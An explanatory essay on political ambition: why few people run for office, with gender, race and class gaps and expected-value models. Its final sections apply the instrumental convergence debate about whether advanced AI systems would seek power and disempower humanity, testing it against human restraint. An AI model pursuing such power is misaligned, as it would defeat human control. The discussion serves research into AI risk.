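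If these figures described the same people, about one in 14 of those who had thought about running would have run. The surveys asked different questions over 12 years, and registered voters probably take more interest in politics than other adults. Even so, the drop from 28% to 2% is too large for these differences to explain much of it.

There are also too few offices for most people to ever hold one, even if everyone wanted to. Lawless and Fox's *It Takes More than a Candidate* counts more than 500,000 elected positions in the United States, or roughly one for every 500 adults.

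### Nascent ambition

In 2005 Richard Fox and Jennifer Lawless introduced the term "nascent ambition" for an interest in holding office that comes before any decision to enter a particular race. They measure it by asking people whether they have ever considered running. The measure is broad and includes both former candidates and a teacher who occasionally thinks about running.

Fox and Lawless wanted to know whether women were scarce in politics only because fewer of them had the careers that usually lead there. They surveyed men and women with similar credentials who worked in law, business, education and politics. *Still a Man's World?*, a chapter in their 2025 book, gives the results of three rounds of the survey.

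| Year | People surveyed | Men who had considered running | Women who had considered running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3,523 | 59% | 43% |
| 2011 | 3,614 | 62% | 46% |
| 2021 | 2,409 | 57% | 40% |

The gap between men's and women's interest in running for office hardly changed in 20 years, although the number of women in Congress doubled. The number of women in office can rise without the gap narrowing because a country needs few candidates compared with the number of people who could run.

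Most people who consider running stop well before becoming candidates. In a wider 2021 sample of college graduates, Lawless and Fox found that 30% of men and 18% of women had taken at least one practical step, such as talking to party leaders or finding out how to get on the ballot. Only 8% of men and 4% of women had ever run.

### When is it worth running?

The rule p(B + I − H) > C can show why someone with political goals might stay out. Suppose a bus driver is considering a run for her city council because she wants later buses. What she could achieve in office is worth $35,000 to her (B), and she values holding office for its own sake at another $5,000 (I). The long meetings and angry emails would be as bad as losing $10,000 (H), so the net benefit of the seat is $30,000. She puts her chance of winning (p) at 0.2.

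The campaign would cost her $5,000 for leaflets and other expenses and $15,000 in wages lost to unpaid leave, or $20,000 in total. On average, running is worth 0.2 × $30,000 = $6,000 to her, which is less than it would cost. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Her situation | p(B + I − H) | C | Does she run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0.2 × (35 + 5 − 10) = 6 | 20 | No |
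| The sitting councillor retires and her party backs her, so p is 0.7 | 0.7 × (35 + 5 − 10) = 21 | 20 | Yes |
| The council may abolish her bus route, so B is 110 | 0.2 × (110 + 5 − 10) = 21 | 20 | Yes |
| She would love being in office, so I is 80 | 0.2 × (35 + 80 − 10) = 21 | 20 | Yes |
| The work would be no trouble at all, so H is 0 | 0.2 × (35 + 5 − 0) = 8 | 20 | No |
| Her employer keeps paying her during the campaign, so C is 5 | 0.2 × (35 + 5 − 10) = 6 | 5 | Yes |

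Making the job more pleasant does little to encourage people to run when they are unlikely to win. A candidate with a one-in-five chance of winning has only that chance of enjoying the improvement, but she pays for the campaign whether she wins or loses. Expensive campaigns should therefore attract people who care intensely about a policy, would love being in office, or can campaign cheaply.

B also depends on who else is running. The citizen-candidate model, which economists developed in the 1990s, treats politicians as ordinary citizens who decide to run. Each citizen has a preferred policy. Running has a cost, and the winner carries out the policy she prefers.

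Suppose the only issue is when the last bus should leave. The driver wants midnight, a shopkeeper wants 10 p.m., and the voters are evenly split between them. Each hour earlier than midnight is as bad for the driver as losing $10,000. If she doesn't run, the shopkeeper wins and she loses the equivalent of $20,000. If she runs, she has an even chance of winning, so her average loss falls to $10,000. Leaving aside I and H, she should run if the campaign costs less than the $10,000 this saves her.

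If another candidate already wants the buses to run until midnight, the driver gains nothing by running and might split the vote. A few candidates can therefore be enough to keep everyone else from running, even in a city where everybody cares about the buses. If nobody ran, somebody would have a reason to. The model explains why most people with political goals don't run, but not why some kinds of people run much less often than others.

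### Ambitious workers who don't run

Carnes and Lupu (2026) report in *How to Elect More Working-Class Americans and Why It Matters* that manual, service, clerical and informal jobs make up about 52% of the American labour force. Only about 2% of state legislators came to office from such jobs. From 2008 to 2016, people with working-class jobs made up 1% of candidates in primary elections for the House of Representatives.

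Carnes and Lupu (2025), in *Are There Social Class Gaps in Nascent Political Ambition?*, used surveys of 13,535 people in eight countries in the Americas to test whether most citizens never run partly because workers are less interested in office. On average, 12% had thought about running in the last few years. Carnes and Lupu separately examined plausible candidates, meaning people who claimed at least six of seven useful qualities, such as honesty and skill at public speaking, and people who said someone had encouraged them to run. In both groups, workers were about as likely as professionals to have considered running, and poorer people about as likely as richer ones. Women were 11 to 14 percentage points less likely than men.

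The result on class is somewhat uncertain. Among everyone surveyed, workers were less likely than professionals to have considered running, and the gap disappeared only among plausible candidates. Only 3% of workers said anyone had encouraged them, compared with 18% of the full sample, so the workers in that group may be unusual. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusion. But few of the surveys asked about occupation, and the estimated gap in individual surveys ranged from 9 points in favour of professionals to 16.5 points in favour of workers. In Britain, Allen and Cutts (2018) did find a class gap in ambition.

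The shortage of workers in American politics must come mostly from something that happens after people become interested in office. Even if workers were half as likely as other people to want office, they would still be about 35% of those who wanted it, but they are only 2% of state legislators.

The cost of running is one likely barrier. In national surveys, workers are more likely than professionals to say they can't run because they can't give up their income or their job. The two groups are about equally likely to dread asking for donations, so workers don't seem unusually shy about campaigning.

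Party leaders are another barrier. In *Keeping Workers Off the Ballot*, Carnes (2016) found that local leaders preferred white-collar professionals to workers, including when they judged hypothetical candidates. Many leaders said they would like more working-class candidates but feared these candidates would have a harder time. That fear is partly self-fulfilling, because a candidate without the party's help is less likely to win. Voters seem to be less of an obstacle, since working-class candidates win votes about as easily as others in both experiments and real elections.

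Workers are no more common in the legislatures of states that pay politicians more. Carnes and Lupu point out that a higher salary also attracts professionals. Another reason, according to the rule, may be that an extra $10,000 in salary is worth only $2,000 to the bus driver when she has a one-in-five chance of winning, and she can't use it to pay her rent during the campaign. Public funding for campaigns doesn't seem to have helped much either. Even if it covered all her campaign expenses, including leaflets, she would still lose $15,000 in wages.

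### Gender, race and feeling qualified

Women's lower ambition to run may have more to do with how they judge their own qualifications. In the 2021 survey by Lawless and Fox, 30% of men and 16% of women thought they were "very qualified" to run, while 14% of men and 30% of women thought they were "not at all qualified". When the researchers took these answers into account, the gender gap in ambition shrank from 16 points to 9.

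That doesn't prove that feeling unqualified causes the gap, because someone who has often imagined running may have talked herself into feeling qualified. Feeling qualified is also not enough by itself to make people consider running. In the 2026 poll, 43% of voters called themselves very or somewhat qualified, but only 28% had thought about running.

Family duties could also contribute to the gap in ambition between men and women. In that poll, the gap was widest among people aged 35 to 49, at 39% of men and 18% of women, and narrowest among those 65 and over, at 30% and 21%. But it was nearly as wide among people aged 50 to 64 as among those aged 35 to 49, and most people in their 50s and early 60s no longer have young children, so childcare can't be the whole explanation.

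Junqueira, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) argue in *Race, Gender, and Nascent Political Ambition* that comparing men with women hides the main divide. They asked Americans about eight offices, deliberately including many Black and Hispanic people, and found that the main gap was between white men and most other citizens. Black and Hispanic women were not consistently less ambitious than Black and Hispanic men, who had about as much ambition as white women. White men stood out most in their interest in local offices, where many political careers begin.

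The results of Junqueira and colleagues conflict with those of Lawless and Fox, who found a gender gap in every racial group. Lawless and Fox sampled college graduates who worked full-time, whereas Junqueira and colleagues studied citizens in general. Perhaps a professional career raises men's political ambition more than women's in every racial group, but neither study tested that.

Ambition also depends on what is at stake. *Gender exclusion and policy threats propel women towards political office, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which women became more interested in running when they saw that women were excluded from a decision that directly affected them. In terms of the rule, B had risen. Experience also matters. *Gender Differences in Climbing up the Ladder* examines 96 years of elections for US senator and governor. Among politicians with little experience, women were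 less likely than men to run for a higher office, but there was no such gap among experienced politicians. Serving in office may have given women confidence, or the less ambitious women may have left politics early.

### Is it the campaign or the job?

Someone who dislikes campaigning might accept a seat if she could have it without an election. Kanthak and Woon (2013), in *Women Don’t Run?*, separated unwillingness to campaign from unwillingness to serve in an experiment with 130 students, half of them women. The students did as many sums as they could in five minutes, then split into groups of five. Each group needed a representative to do more sums, and everyone's pay depended heavily on the representative's score, so all the members had a financial reason to want the best person in the job.

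In one part of the experiment, a computer picked the representative at random from the volunteers. In another, the members held an election. Each candidate paid $2 to run, earned $1 for every vote and wrote the group a short message, which did not have to be true. As in the citizen-candidate model, these payments gave some members a reason to run and others a reason to stay out. If everyone had cared only about money, between one and four of the five members of each group would have run.

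When a computer chose who got a job, 77% of men and 72% of women volunteered for it. When an election decided who got the same job, 67% of men ran but only 43% of women did, so many of the women must have disliked something about the election itself.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Women Don't Run?* summarizes the full study, which had 350 students. In some elections, running involved no fee and no payment for votes. In others, the group saw each candidate's true score instead of a message.

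| Type of election | Men who ran | Women who ran |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' own messages, with a fee | 72.5% | 50% |
| Candidates' own messages, free | 78% | 60% |
| True scores, with a fee | 72.1% | 55.3% |
| True scores, free | 82.5% | 80% |

The gap almost disappeared when the election was both free and truthful. The effect of truthfulness alone is less clear. The third row's gap of about 17 points could be due to chance, but it is nearly as large as the reliable 18-point gap in the row above.

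*Does the Presence or Absence of Elections Remove Gender Differences in Ambition* uses a survey to compare interest in elected office with interest in becoming a judge or running a government agency. Among American adults in 2019, 2% were working towards elected office, 17% were open to it and 81% had no interest. The figures for the other posts were similar, and women were less interested than men in both kinds of post. Removing the election would therefore probably neither attract many new applicants nor close the gender gap.

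Many people may have ruled out becoming a judge because they aren't lawyers, so the researchers also questioned 522 law students, who could realistically hold any of these posts. Among the students, 12% were actively considering the judiciary and 8% elected office, a modest difference. Most weren't actively considering either.

The experiment and the survey may disagree because the jobs were so different. The representative in the experiment only had to do sums, so the election was the only unpleasant part. The 211 people the survey team interviewed about politics complained about the scrutiny, fundraising and self-promotion of a campaign, but also about the conflict, long hours and blame that come with office. The complaints about campaigning belong to C and those about office to H. Dread of blame is close to responsibility aversion. Abolishing elections would remove only the burdens of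 campaigning.

### Who does run?

In Pew's survey, only a quarter of the people who had ever run for office were women. About 82% were white, compared with 66% of all adults, and 16% had a postgraduate degree, compared with 10% of all adults. The figures for candidates come from just 112 people, so each could easily be several points too high or too low. Because Pew asked whether people had ever run, the results also partly reflect elections from decades ago.

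Personality may affect who wants to run and who wins. Allen and Cutts found a "personality gap" in political ambition in Britain. Dynes, Hassell and colleagues found in *Personality and Gendered Selection Processes in the Political Pipeline* that women of every personality type were less likely than similar men to seek office in American cities and towns. Men and women who wanted office were equally conscientious, but among those who held it, women were much more conscientious than men. This may be because parties or voters expect more of women, or because less conscientious women drop out before election day.

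Dark traits could also make office more attractive. Narcissists, for example, should enjoy being public figures (a high I). Two Canadian experiments by Scott Pruysers and Julie Blais, which Carnes and Lupu cite, provide a hint of this. In the first, in 2018, a little encouragement didn't raise people's ambition much. In the second, in 2019, encouragement could sway women who were narcissistic and men who were short of money. If that is right, a party that appeals to everyone for candidates may hear back mainly from people who want to be admired or need the salary.

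### Does it help to ask?

People who have been encouraged to run for office are much more likely to have considered it. Lawless and Fox estimate that a typical woman in their sample had a 36% chance of having considered running if nobody had suggested it to her. The figure was 70% if someone in politics had suggested it, 75% if family, friends or colleagues had, and 93% if both had. Men responded similarly, but more of them had received such a suggestion. Party leaders had approached 11% of men and 6% of women.

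These numbers almost certainly overstate the effect of encouragement, because people tend to encourage friends who already talk about running, and party leaders approach people who turn up at meetings. Encouragement from political figures may still matter more for some groups than others. Junqueira and colleagues found smaller gaps in ambition between white men and everyone else among people whom political figures had encouraged. Encouragement from other sources was linked to ambition especially strongly in white men.

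The best evidence is a field experiment in 1,842 local Republican meetings, described in *How to Elect More Women*. Party leaders sent messages that encouraged women to run and asked members to support them. More women then became delegates. Because the most effective messages addressed both candidates and voters, it is unclear how many women changed their minds about running and how many won more votes.

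Being a party delegate also takes far less time and money than running for public office. A phone call may be enough to persuade someone to give up a few evenings, but the bus driver would have to spend $20,000 on a campaign for an average return of $6,000. If a party leader only tells her she would make a good councillor, she still stands to lose $14,000 on average.

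## Does wanting other things lead people to seek power?

The bus driver who stays out of the council race still wants later buses, and a seat would help her get them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means. Philosophers debate it mainly because they want to know whether advanced AI systems would seek power over humanity, but it also applies to people, and several of these philosophers use ordinary human behaviour as evidence.

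### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse. In the case of power, they are:

- Goal Realization: having power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

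Bostrom argues that because power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, many agents are likely to seek it. Thorstad objects that a person has many goals at once and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

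Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad grants that poor odds are part of the reason, but thinks most people also find world domination "rather unappealing".

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives a different kind of reason for not pursuing a billion dollars. The money might help Gallow achieve a great deal, but Gallow values the time it would take more, and would probably fail anyway. A quick and certain route to the billion might therefore change Gallow's mind, whereas Thorstad would refuse to rob the bank even if it took five minutes and nobody could catch him.

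These examples show that people don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. They are weaker evidence about what people would do if they had a real chance at great power, because people are poor judges of their own restraint. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, for example, broke their own rules.

### Robbing sixteen people at once

One experiment comes fairly close to Thorstad's example of a bank robbery. *Selfish to the Masses*, by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, describes a game in which an anonymous player, the robber, could take up to half the earnings of 16 other people, or about €100 in all. The experiment had 640 participants. More than half of those who played the robber took the maximum, and nearly all took something. Yet the same people were fairly generous in games with a single partner.

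According to the University of Zurich, the researchers' explanation is that people dislike large differences between themselves and others. Taking €100 from one person would leave that person far worse off, but taking it from 16 people costs each only about €6. A robber can therefore gain a lot without harming any one person much.

This result is evidence against the idea that most people would turn down a large, safe gain at other people's expense. But the rules of the game offered theft as an option, so the robbers broke no law and frightened nobody. Taking money once is also very different from seeking lasting control. The experiment is most relevant to people who already have power over many strangers, such as a minister who can take a little from every taxpayer.

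### Ordinary ambitions

People pursue modest forms of power when they earn qualifications, ask for raises, save money and make useful friends. Thorstad accepts this. Goal Pursuit therefore seems true of people if "power" means, as it did for Hobbes, any means of obtaining future goods.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* that most people don't seek greater power because it is seldom worth the effort in their circumstances. People are roughly evenly matched, so anyone who tries to dominate others will meet capable opponents, and people usually gain more from cooperation than from conflict. 80,000 Hours also points out that many of the cleverest people study obscure subjects at universities instead of seeking wealth or office.

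Cooperation lets people pursue their goals without ruling anyone. If the bus driver only wants a ride home after midnight, she can pay for a taxi. If the bus company is breaking its contract with the city, she can join a residents' group that takes it to court. She can also vote for a candidate who will do the council work for her. Trade, law and delegation all reduce what she would gain from holding a council seat herself (B). But all three depend on courts and officials who do their jobs, much as the security of Hobbes's modest citizens depends on a common power.

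One person can have power without leaving anyone else with less. Tarsney imagines a group of friends who all want the same pizza toppings but would defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each could get any pizza just by asking, so each has complete power over the order. People have to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Larger goals are harder to achieve by these means. Someone who wants night buses in every city can't buy them, and may not find a candidate who wants them as much. Richard Ngo, a researcher cited by 80,000 Hours, suggests that agents benefit from seeking power only if their goals are large-scale or long-term, like those of a dictator who wants a place in history. Most people want things like a happy family and interesting work, and ruling a country would do little for either.

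### When great power is within reach

Tarsney gives a more precise account of when the thesis should predict behaviour. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or bring them about with a wider range of probabilities. Suppose one position offers every possibility that another does and some extra ones, and an agent gives up nothing by taking it. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we should expect it to choose that position more often than not.

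Real positions are rarely this easy to compare, because each usually offers something the other doesn't. A version of Tarsney's proof with invented details shows the difficulty. A hospital will choose one of four possible rotas at random. A nurse can join one of two committees. The first would let her rule out one rota, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. The second would let her raise one rota's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. The table shows her chance of getting a rota she likes.

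| What the nurse wants | Striking out one rota | Favouring one rota |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad rota (she likes the other three equally) | 100% | 83% |
| To get one good rota (she dislikes the other three equally) | 33% | 50% |

A nurse who is easy to please should join the first committee, and one who is hard to please should join the second. So neither committee offers more power in a sense that would let us predict which one nurses will choose without knowing something about what they want.

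This problem disappears when someone can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whoever had it could do everything that either committee allows. Tarsney argues that even near-absolute power would tempt almost any agent, unless the agent already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal. But in the present human world, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like that. Seeking power is also risky for them, and may mean giving up a "quiet, carefree, private life". Tarsney concludes that the thesis may be little help in predicting how agents in such a world will behave.

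If he is right, the restraint of ordinary people is weak evidence against the thesis, because hardly any of them have had a chance at near-absolute power. This also makes his version hard to test on people.

Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, but he recognises that a real agent might dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we knew nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. We do have some data on people. In the six-country experiment, about twice as many paid to have power as paid to avoid it.

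### A ten-million-dollar theft

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three conditions that must hold before seeking power makes sense for an agent. First, the agent must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must consider a plan for gaining power. Many employees, for example, have never thought of embezzling from their company. Second, it must care about results far enough ahead to make use of the power. Spending ten years gaining power doesn't help someone who needs something this week. Third, its options and motives as a whole must favour the attempt.

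Carlsmith illustrates this last condition with an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of succeeding, and if she does, she will have to flee abroad and live under another name. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how much she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

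Suppose her present life is worth 40 to her, the money and life on the run are worth 100, and lying and stealing feel as bad as losing 30. Failure would be worth −80. With even odds of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) + 0.5 × (−80) = −5 on average, which is less than 40, so she stays honest. If she were certain to succeed, the theft would be worth 70 and she would do it. A colleague who minds lying and stealing as much as losing 70 would value a certain theft at only 30 and still refuse. At even odds both women stay honest, so their employer can't tell which one would steal if she were sure to succeed.

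The rule p(B + I − H) > C leaves out this fear of failure because it includes the burden of making an attempt but no further harm if the attempt fails. That is nearly right for a staff nurse who applies for a promotion but badly wrong for someone planning a coup.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for extreme power-seeking assume an agent that could succeed very easily and by many routes. Such an agent needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route that doesn't involve anything it objects to, so even a slight preference for having the power would be enough to motivate it. If success is harder, the details of the agent's motives matter much more.

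People seldom have such easy options, and societies try to keep them rare. Carlsmith notes that we prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He doubts that anyone could be trusted if crime were easy.

### How people choose their plans

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power. Thorstad examines one such proof, published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, a nurse can take a job that leaves three later careers open to her, or a job that leads only to a fourth. If each of the four careers is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a three in four chance that she will prefer the first job. In this sense, most goals favour keeping one's options open.

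Thorstad objects that real people don't get their goals at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but that doesn't make a decent person 75% likely to commit one. To predict what people will do, we need to know how they acquire their values.

Turner has since argued that convergence depends on how an agent chooses its plans as well as on its goals and the world around it. The world determines which plans would work and what each would sacrifice, but the agent chooses among them. Even if most of the plans that would end hunger in a country within a year involve seizing its farms and ports, most people who want to end hunger may not try to seize them. One person may consider only honest plans and accept a lower chance of success. Another may settle for the first plan that seems good enough,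 such as opening a food bank.

Two people with the same goal and opportunities may still differ in whether they seek power because they choose plans differently. This is plausible, but it explains little unless we can find out how people choose plans before we see what they do. Researchers could ask people to list every way they can think of to achieve something they care about, then offer them a powerful position that would help. If those who hadn't listed such a position accepted it as readily as those who had, many people may do without power because seeking it doesn't occur to them.

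### What each explanation predicts

These explanations of human restraint agree about most of what people do now. They disagree about what would happen if circumstances changed.

| Why people hold back | If success becomes likelier | If trying takes less time and money | If their goals become larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would probably fail | Many more seek power | Some more do | Some more do |
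| Trying costs too much | Some more do | Many more do | Some more do |
| Trade, law or delegation serves them as well | Little change | Little change | More do, if their goals outgrow these means |
| They object to what they would have to do | Little change | Little change | Some give way, but others never do |
| They dislike having power | Little change | Little change | Some accept it reluctantly |
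| They don't think of it | Little change until someone suggests it | Little change until someone suggests it | More may think of it |

Several of these reasons may apply to the same person. If the bus driver had a safe seat and a free campaign, she might discover that she also dislikes telling people what to do. Researchers therefore learn most from people who would probably gain power if they tried and would give up little to get it, because poor odds and large sacrifices can't explain what those people do.

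### Rulers who face few checks

A president near the end of a final term is in roughly this position. He already holds great power and controls much of what he would need to keep it. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from the year 2000. At least a third of those who reached the end of their prescribed term tried to stay in office. Excluding the world's strongest democracies, the share was about half.

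About a third of the attempts failed. Versteeg and colleagues found that widespread popular resistance was nearly always the reason and that courts were mostly ineffective. Like Boehm's hunter-gatherers, citizens restrained a would-be ruler by acting together.

Few presidents broke the law openly. Only 5% of the attempts involved illegally delaying or cancelling elections, according to Defense One (2020). Some presidents introduced a new constitution and claimed that it reset their term count, while others arranged for a loyal successor. Vladimir Putin endorsed Dmitry Medvedev for president, served as his prime minister for four years, and could then return for two more terms, which a constitutional reform had lengthened to six years each. This fits Carlsmith's point about routes, since reluctance to break the law does little to restrain a ruler who can get the same result legally. But these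 presidents may have worried less about breaking the law than about the protests that cancelling an election would cause.

The lower rate in strong democracies is what we would expect if poor odds hold people back, since presidents there are less likely to succeed if they try to overstay. But they may also have less to fear from leaving office. Where the next government might jail them, presidents may cling to power for safety, as Hobbes would expect.

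Presidents are also likely to be fonder of power than most people, as Russell argued, so a smaller share of ordinary citizens would probably cling to office. We can't assume that the presidents who left on time were content to go, since some must have expected that an attempt to stay would fail.

Heirs to thrones would be a better test in one respect, because they didn't have to want power to receive it. Historians could compare heirs who faced a strong parliament with heirs who faced a weak one, and count how many in each group tried to extend their authority. If poor odds are the main thing that stops ordinary people from seeking power, most heirs who faced a weak parliament should have tried. If most people dislike power or have little use for it, many of those heirs should have left governing to ministers. A royal upbringing might still make heirs more attached to power than other people.

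### People who gave up secure power

American presidents usually left after two terms long before the law required it. Wikipedia's *Term limit* describes this as an informal tradition that became law in 1951, after Franklin D. Roosevelt won a third and a fourth term. In Mexico, Porfirio Díaz evaded term limits and ran for eight terms before going into exile in 1911.

The American tradition of presidents leaving after two terms is limited evidence that they gave up power willingly, because a president who wanted a third term would have had to win another election, and voters who valued the custom might have punished him for breaking it. George Washington is a better example, because he could almost certainly have won a third term in 1796 and chose to retire. Nelson Mandela also left office in 1999 after one term as president of South Africa, although the constitution allowed him a second.

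Mandela and Washington still had goals for their countries when they gave up power, so having large goals doesn't always make people keep power that would help achieve those goals. But neither case shows a dislike of power. Mandela was 80 and Washington was tired of office, so the burden of the job (H) may have grown too heavy. Both could expect a successor from their own side to continue much of their work, which is a form of delegation. They also won lasting admiration for leaving, and may have been glad to trade some power for status.

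Historians could partly separate these motives by looking at when rulers leave and what they do next. Rulers who are delegating would probably stay on if the likely successor opposed their goals. Those who are worn out would probably accept a lighter post that still had influence, such as choosing the party's candidates. Those who dislike power itself would probably turn down the lighter post too, even if they were healthy and trusted no successor.
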